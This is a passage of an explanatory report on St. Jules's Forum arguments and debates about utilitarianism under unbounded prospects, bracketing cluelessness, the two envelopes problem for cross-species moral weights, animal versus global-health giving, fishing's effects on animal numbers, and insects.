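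Another user pointed out that no finite brain could store the genie's answer if the number might be arbitrarily large. St. Jules conceded that the story was unrealistic, putting the chance that arbitrarily large brains are possible below 1%, compared with more than 80% for an infinite universe. But they noted that the two theorems don't depend on anyone learning a number. They also don't think rationality requires avoiding such traps in every imaginable case. They wrote, "I'd rather hypothetically lose than definitely lose," about giving up a principle they believed in just to be safe from a genie.

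A bounded utility function, the remedy St. Jules had suggested for Pascalian problems, avoids the genie's trap. But someone asked what happens if you are sure utility has an upper bound, don't know what it is, and think its expected value is infinite. St. Jules agreed that the problem returns if you average the possible utility functions in a way that leaves the result unbounded. You could rescale the functions first, or have delegates for the competing theories bargain in a "moral parliament", though St. Jules believed other approaches to moral uncertainty can be exploited too.

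Much of the criticism was about the writing. Readers complained that St. Jules relied too heavily on citations, named axioms without explaining them, and claimed too much in the title, "Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining". After some early downvotes, St. Jules had posted possible complaints as separate comments so that readers could agree with them anonymously, and asked readers to leave those comments at zero karma. St. Jules then rewrote the summary and the case for unbounded effects, cut a contested argument about influence without causation, and chose a longer title about what the arguments for utilitarianism imply under unbounded prospects. The theorems held up better in the discussion than the genie example, and the new title fits them better, though one user preferred the old title because it was both accurate and likely to get clicks.

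### Bracketing and people who might never exist

In the St Petersburg game, you know the probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases where you don't know them, and represents your uncertainty with a set of probabilities.

In a lightly altered version of their example, funding malaria nets gives a child 10 units of welfare, and granting a sick child's wish gives 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if you grant the wish, but could be from 20% to 80% if you fund the nets. The future is then worth 5 with the wish and between −70 and 20 with the nets, a range wide enough to outweigh the benefit to either child. (The paper starts the range at 30%, but then the nets could never be better for the future than the wish, so the future would count against them instead of being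 set aside.) Bottom-up bracketing sets the future aside and compares only the benefits to the two children, 10 and 1.

Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, in which you find the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly at least as good, then check whether those groups agree. They prefer it because the bottom-up version can favor an option that is certain to produce less welfare. Suppose option A gives you 1 unit and gives 10 to one of two strangers, while option B gives you nothing and gives 20 to the other stranger. If you have no idea which stranger is which, the bottom-up version sets both aside and favors A because of your 1 unit, although B produces 20 units in total and A only 11. *Impartial Partially* accepts this result, because you are the only person with a clear reason to object to either choice.

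Both versions have trouble with people who would exist under only one option. Suppose funding nets makes both a wonderful far future and a terrible one slightly more likely, by different routes. Everyone who would exist only in the wonderful future has a clear reason to favour the nets, and everyone who would exist only in the terrible one has a clear reason to oppose them. None of these people can be set aside, so you are as clueless as before. St. Jules therefore expected that bottom-up bracketing "would rarely be action-guiding in practice without counterpart relations", which match possible individuals across outcomes.

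In St. Jules's sketch, borrowed partly from Thomas, an individual's counterpart is the average of those who would exist only under the other option. They defended this matching by arguing that identity is already a matter of degree. You count as the same person as your younger self because your memories and dispositions have common causes, including your brain and DNA. Two different people also share some of those causes, and a person and a chicken share fewer.

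If the matching excluded nearly all merely possible individuals, bracketing would work much like a strict person-affecting view. St. Jules thought it would probably favour helping people alive today, since most farmed animals alive now will die before a donation could reach them.

Kollin and colleagues had seen the difficulty and mention counterparts as a possible answer, but suggest that assessing regions of space and time instead of people may be better. A judge in the 2026 essay competition, apparently their co-author Jesse Clifton, pointed to St. Jules's proposal as a way to get a clear verdict, but thought it fit poorly with Impartial Partially's focus on individual people. Impartial Partially agreed, and called inventing a counterpart for someone a nonstarter. If one possible person would suffer terribly and another would escape malaria, they argued, perhaps there is no clear answer,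 and a theory shouldn't manufacture one.

DiGiovanni, another co-author, accepted that a theory isn't wrong just because it gives no guidance, but said the lack of guidance did count against Impartial Partially's claim to have preserved it. Impartial Partially narrowed the claim to cases where guidance is plausibly available. St. Jules was less patient with such theories, writing that if a theory practically never gives guidance, they would "just move onto other theories" that might.

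By then, Impartial Partially had offered another way to set the far future aside, by treating a tiny chance of severe suffering as a minor harm. St. Jules thought this would probably often give clear verdicts, but objected that it would also cover almost anyone not yet conceived, because any particular individual is so unlikely to exist. Even if you caused millions more chickens to be factory farmed each year, the risk to each possible chicken would still count as minor. Impartial Partially called the implication troubling and suggested focusing instead on whichever chickens would actually exist and suffer.

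## How much animals count, and how many an action affects

Suppose you think a chicken's welfare is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human's or just as much. If you average the two values, a chicken counts for 0.505 of a human, so two chickens matter slightly more than one person. If you instead average the number of chickens a person is worth, which is either 100 or 1, you get 50.5, and a chicken counts for only about 0.02 of a human. Sparing ten chickens some harm is then about five times as good as sparing one person a comparable harm under the first method, and about a fifth as good under the second.

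| | Human's value held at 1 | Chicken's value held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If a chicken counts for 1% | Human 1, chicken 0.01 | Human 100, chicken 1 |
| If a chicken counts equally | Human 1, chicken 1 | Human 1, chicken 1 |
| Average | Human 1, chicken 0.505 | Human 50.5, chicken 1 |

Both columns have the same ratios and probabilities. The 25-fold gap comes from the top row, where fixing the chicken's value at 1 makes everything at stake a hundred times larger.

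Philosophers know a similar puzzle about money. One of two envelopes holds twice as much as the other, and you pick one. The other envelope holds either half or double what you have, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy raised the animal version in 2018, while discussing how to divide money between humans and animals. He found it more intuitive to hold the human's value fixed, but was bothered that he had no clear principle for doing so.

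Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that the answer depends on what you are unsure about. Suppose you care only about how many neurons fire per second in the brain's pleasure centres, and you have measured this in humans but not in elephants. Two elephants together might have half as much of this activity as one human or twice as much, with each equally likely. Because you know the human figure, you can set it at 1, which gives the elephants an average of 1.25 and leaves you no reason to switch back to the human.

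You might instead know all the facts but be unable to decide whether brains should count equally or in proportion to their size. If an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (Tomasik knows this figure is out of date), two elephants are worth two humans if brains count equally and half a human if size matters. You could average these and get 1.25 again. But each view only ranks outcomes, and multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking. If you do that to the view that favours big brains, the human averages 500.5 and the two elephants 251, so the human now outweighs them. Tomasik thinks no multiplier is the right one, so the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is moral. He prefers to imagine a parliament in his head whose factions bargain over how to split his resources.

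### Holding the human fixed

St. Jules shared this scepticism until around December 2023 and had been working on a piece against comparing moral weights across species. They ended up arguing the opposite in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024), where they hold the value of human welfare fixed and measure other animals against it.

Their reason is that we value our own experiences directly, before we have a theory of them. If you learned that humans have 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion, a burn would matter to you as much as before. Theories of consciousness try to explain the experience that already seems bad, so someone who can't choose between two such theories is unsure about a fact, namely how much of that experience chickens have. St. Jules compares this to someone who values water finding out that ice is water. They would learn that the world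 contained more water, but they wouldn't value each litre differently. On this account, much of the uncertainty that looked moral is empirical, and Tomasik agrees that empirical uncertainty is manageable.

We have no direct access to a chicken's pain. Holding the chicken's value fixed also fails if there is any chance that chickens don't matter at all, because a human would then be worth infinitely many chickens.

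St. Jules admits that a single human reference point isn't enough. A particular pain might matter twice or half as much as a particular thwarted preference, so the two envelopes problem arises again within one person. St. Jules would hold each human reference point fixed in turn, work out how much animals count relative to it, and use something like Tomasik's parliament to decide between the results.

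They expect chickens to have a fair amount of moral weight whichever reference point you choose. Suppose that, for any moral reason that applies to a human, a similar reason is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken, with at least a hundredth of the strength. A chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, of a human's. At exactly that weight, helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people, but helping 100,000 is worse.

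Some of those probabilities are hard to call empirical. Kant thought we had duties only to rational beings, and later philosophers in his tradition have argued that we also have duties to animals. St. Jules left open whether they are applying Kant's reasons more widely or proposing different ones, which might be much weaker.

### What the solution leaves unsolved

A commenter, Owen, asked whether St. Jules meant that the two envelopes problem remained and also needed "an entirely different type of solution". St. Jules replied that they had solved it for people who have settled on a moral theory and an attitude to risk and are unsure only about the facts. For uncertainty between moral theories, St. Jules mostly recommended methods that don't need a common scale. Owen thought it would be clearer to say that there isn't a two envelopes problem for moral weights, and added that people often can't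 tell which kind of uncertainty they have.

Owen also doubted that the factual half was solved. If intelligent aliens suffer in their own way, humans who hold human suffering fixed may conclude that an alien matters more in expectation, while aliens reasoning the same way conclude that a human does. If you didn't know which species you belonged to and then found out, you would predictably favor helping the other one. The usual solution to the money version is to start with a view about how much the envelopes are likely to contain. If you then find $100 in yours, the other may not be equally likely to hold $50 or $200. Owen thought we needed a similar starting view about suffering.

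St. Jules readily accepted the result about aliens, since the two species have different evidence and could trade favours. Owen replied with an example of two people who think malaria nets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming or half as good. One studies nets, gets a reasonable sense of their value, and now prefers deworming, while the other studies deworming and now prefers nets. By switching, each gives up expertise that would have made their work 10% more effective, so beforehand both would want to promise not to switch.

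St. Jules objected that they would regret the promise later, but saw a point in its favour. You know that if you had gathered the other evidence, you would have reached the opposite view, and "It seems like you shouldn't ignore that." St. Jules thought the same might apply to humans and aliens. This concession means that feeling human pain may not be enough to justify holding its value fixed.

Another commenter had once agreed with St. Jules but later changed their mind. If welfare grows with the square of the number of neurons rather than in proportion to it, humans may have far more welfare than we would otherwise think. The commenter argued that stubbing your toe can't tell you which theory is right, because neither predicts how bad a stubbed toe should feel in absolute terms. St. Jules would give the stubbed toe the same value under both theories, since both are meant to explain it. The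 commenter was still working through the mathematics and did not concede.

### Rethink Priorities' moral weights

This question matters a great deal for Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project, which estimated the welfare ranges of farmed species from their behaviour and brain features, combining results from several theories of what that evidence shows. Its median estimate for a chicken is 0.332 of a human's range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.869. (Grilo used the project's medians to correct Ambitious Impact's estimates after St. Jules asked about them.) The project sets the human value at 1 under every theory, so if that choice is arbitrary, the averages are too.

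In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) defended the method. Shiller described the post as a product of discussions with St. Jules and four others, thanked St. Jules for comments, and pointed readers to their earlier post. Shiller's main argument, which St. Jules also makes, is that how bad a pricked finger feels doesn't depend on which theory of neurons and suffering is right, and that learning how much chickens suffer shouldn't make your migraine any better or worse. Shiller had also influenced St. Jules, who credited Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of treating the problem as uncertainty relative to what we experience directly.

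St. Jules is thanked in a footnote for stressing that differences in a measure such as brain size might not correspond to equal differences in value. Shiller answers that the project uses these measures only as evidence about suffering, not to define what makes suffering matter.

Shiller and St. Jules disagree more about comparing value across moral theories. The project mostly avoids such comparisons by assuming hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. Shiller thinks theories that aren't too different can share a scale. If pleasure is valuable for the same reasons on two theories, but autonomy is valuable only on the second, you can treat pleasure as equally valuable on both and work out the value of autonomy from the trade-offs the second theory allows. St. Jules accepts that this may work for some pairs of theories, but is usually more sceptical. Shiller acknowledges that the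 method could favour whichever theory counts the most things as valuable, but isn't sure that would be wrong.

In the replies, a user called titotal brought up aliens again, imagining one with a 25% chance of having ten times as many neurons as you, a 25% chance of having a tenth as many and a 50% chance of having the same number. The alien's expected neuron count is 3.025 times yours. If neurons determine how much someone counts, you should rescue the alien before your human friend. The alien, reasoning in the same way, should rescue your friend before its own. titotal thought this had to be a mistake because the situation was so symmetrical, and that a method that fails for aliens probably fails for chickens too.

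Lukas Finnveden described someone who has forgotten what pleasure and pain feel like and is indifferent between helping a human and an alien. They accept a penny to help the human. Then they feel something, treat the value of that feeling as fixed, and pay two pennies to help the alien instead, so they were certain to lose a penny overall. St. Jules replied that humans are never in this position, because we have all felt pain before we start theorising about it.

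That answers the story about pennies better than the worry behind it. Shiller had replied that the loss disappears if you start with probabilities for how bad human and alien experiences might be, and update them when you feel something. Finnveden agreed, but had never seen anyone do this. You would have to ask whether pain turned out worse than you should have expected, and count humans for more if it did. Finnveden suspected that nobody tries because the exercise makes no sense, and that the question is about values after all.

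### Animals or global health?

The Forum held a debate week in October 2024 on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. Its staff described the event in *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*.

On the last day, a donor to global health criticised a common argument for animal charities in *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed*. The argument is that if animal charities would be hundreds of times better under some assumptions, even a small chance that those assumptions are true is enough to favour these charities. The post's counterexample is two identical charities, each equally likely to do 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, independently of the other. Averaging the ratio of their results makes each look about 250 times as good as the other. The donor accepted that the argument works if the value of helping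 humans is fixed, linked to St. Jules's case for fixing it, and wrote, "I don't buy it".

The donor's own doubts were about hedonism. They gave to global health largely because people want to live, and in an illustration they made saving lives worth far more if hedonism is false:

| | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism true (50%) | 1 | 500 |
| Hedonism false (50%) | 1,000 | 1 |
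| Average | 500.5 | 250.5 |

St. Jules asked how the donor was comparing the strength of desires, both between humans and other animals and between the desire to live and other desires. St. Jules thought animals probably also matter substantially on theories based on desires or preferences. St. Jules's *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonistic views* appeared on the Forum three days after the donor's post.

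*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* already contained part of the case. It cites an experiment in which pigs learned to press one lever repeatedly when a drug made them anxious, and to alternate between two levers otherwise. The pigs then also pressed one lever repeatedly when something else made them anxious. St. Jules takes this as a sign that animals may have something like a concept of feeling bad, and so preferences that resemble beliefs. St. Jules also quotes a warning that an animal might learn to tell such states apart without being aware of them. As far as St. Jules knew, nobody had tried the experiment on birds.

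The donor eventually replied that under hedonism, animal welfare probably comes out ahead, by a factor of about 3.3 after discounts for weaker evidence. But the donor thought much besides pleasure matters, since most people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them endless pleasure. St. Jules had suggested comparing desires by how strongly they hold our attention. The donor said this was like looking for your keys under the streetlight, and described flinching at the dentist's despite wanting to keep still. St. Jules answered that a flinch may involve a different, morally irrelevant kind of attention. They added that if there is no way to compare preferences between species, you can't say that the animals' preferences matter less. This argument also gives no reason to rank animals above people.

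Elsewhere in the debate, St. Jules asked a user who favoured contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what we could justify to one another, whether their version would require special concern for "fetuses, embryos, zygotes and even uncombined sperm cells and eggs". A third person called this "a very good, probing question" and pointed out that it had not been answered. The contractualist said they were delighted by St. Jules's comments and would reply after reading the material St. Jules had linked.

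St. Jules had also commented on Ariel Simnegar's 2023 post urging Open Philanthropy to give animals most of its funding for present-day causes. Hamish McDoodles argued there that counting neurons in the cortex would make a chicken's weight about a hundredth of Rethink Priorities' estimate, and that campaigns to free hens from cages would then fall from 700 times as effective as leading health charities to 0.7 times. "Michael", almost certainly St. Jules, pointed out that 700 divided by 100 is 7. McDoodles conceded that animal charities were still ahead by an order of magnitude, and Simnegar quoted the concession a year later in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*.

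St. Jules once defended neuron counts, but colleagues and further research changed their mind. In the same thread, they asked what humans have that would make excruciating pain far worse for them than for a chicken, if a chicken can feel such pain too. Nick Laing suggested our more advanced consciousness and self-awareness. St. Jules thought this was possible, but noted that intense pain takes over our attention and may leave little room for self-awareness.

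### Fish, and the animals they eat

A moral weight is of little use until you know how many animals an action affects. In 2024, St. Jules wrote posts about fishing, where it isn't even clear whether the number goes up or down.

As a simple illustration, suppose that when boats take a fraction F of a fish stock each year, the stock settles at 1000 × (1 − F) tonnes, so it would settle at 1,000 tonnes if nobody fished it. The yearly catch is then F × 1000 × (1 − F) tonnes. When F is 0.8, the stock settles at 200 tonnes and the boats catch 160. If people start eating less fish and F drops to 0.5, the boats catch only 100 tonnes at first, but the stock gradually recovers to 500 tonnes and the catch rises to 250. F would have to fall below 0.2 before the long-run catch was smaller than the original 160 tonnes.

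So when a stock is overfished, eating less of it can eventually increase the catch. Once fishing is light enough, further reductions lower the catch. In the same example, cutting F from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it from 250 to 210. Policies against overfishing raise the same problem for anyone who wants fewer fish killed by fishing, since a well-managed fishery may catch more than a depleted one.

Fishing also affects animals that nobody catches. Catching large predators, such as cod or tuna, leaves more of the smaller fish they would have eaten, and catching small fish may leave more of the tiny crustaceans further down the food chain. Because one predator can eat many smaller animals, catching it may increase the total number alive. Whether that is good depends on whether those animals' lives are worth living and how much each one counts.

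People who claim that giving up fish saves a certain number of animals a year usually assume that every fish you don't buy stays alive. For wild fish, you can't tell even the direction of the effect without knowing the state of the stock and what the fish eat. The claim is safer for farmed fish, because farms breed them to meet demand, although many eat feed made from wild fish.

### Insects and tiny probabilities

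Smaller animals are more numerous, and we can be less sure that they matter. Owen worried that holding a human's value fixed would let insects, and perhaps even single-celled organisms, outweigh everything else despite only a tiny chance that they matter.

St. Jules had rejected a similar result when it favoured large animals. A brain might contain many overlapping conscious parts, and their number might grow extremely fast with the number of neurons. Even a small chance of this could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans, which St. Jules called absurd. Owen asked what St. Jules would tell someone who felt the same way about chickens.

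St. Jules agreed that anyone who simply maximises expected welfare is exposed to this, and blamed the maximising. They would instead divide resources into buckets based on different moral views and attitudes to risk, so that insects get a share but not everything. There might be one bucket for humans, one for mammals and birds, one for all vertebrates, others covering progressively more invertebrates, and a last one for the view that almost everything is conscious.

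St. Jules also argued that people who ignore small probabilities should do so consistently. Someone might refuse to help chickens because they think there is only a 1% chance that a chicken matters as much as a human and a 99% chance that it doesn't matter at all. To be consistent, they should also refuse to stake everything on a single project for humans with a 1% chance of success. They could still fund many such projects at once, because if the risks are independent, some will probably succeed. Helping more chickens doesn't spread the risk, because if one chicken doesn't matter, the others probably don't either.
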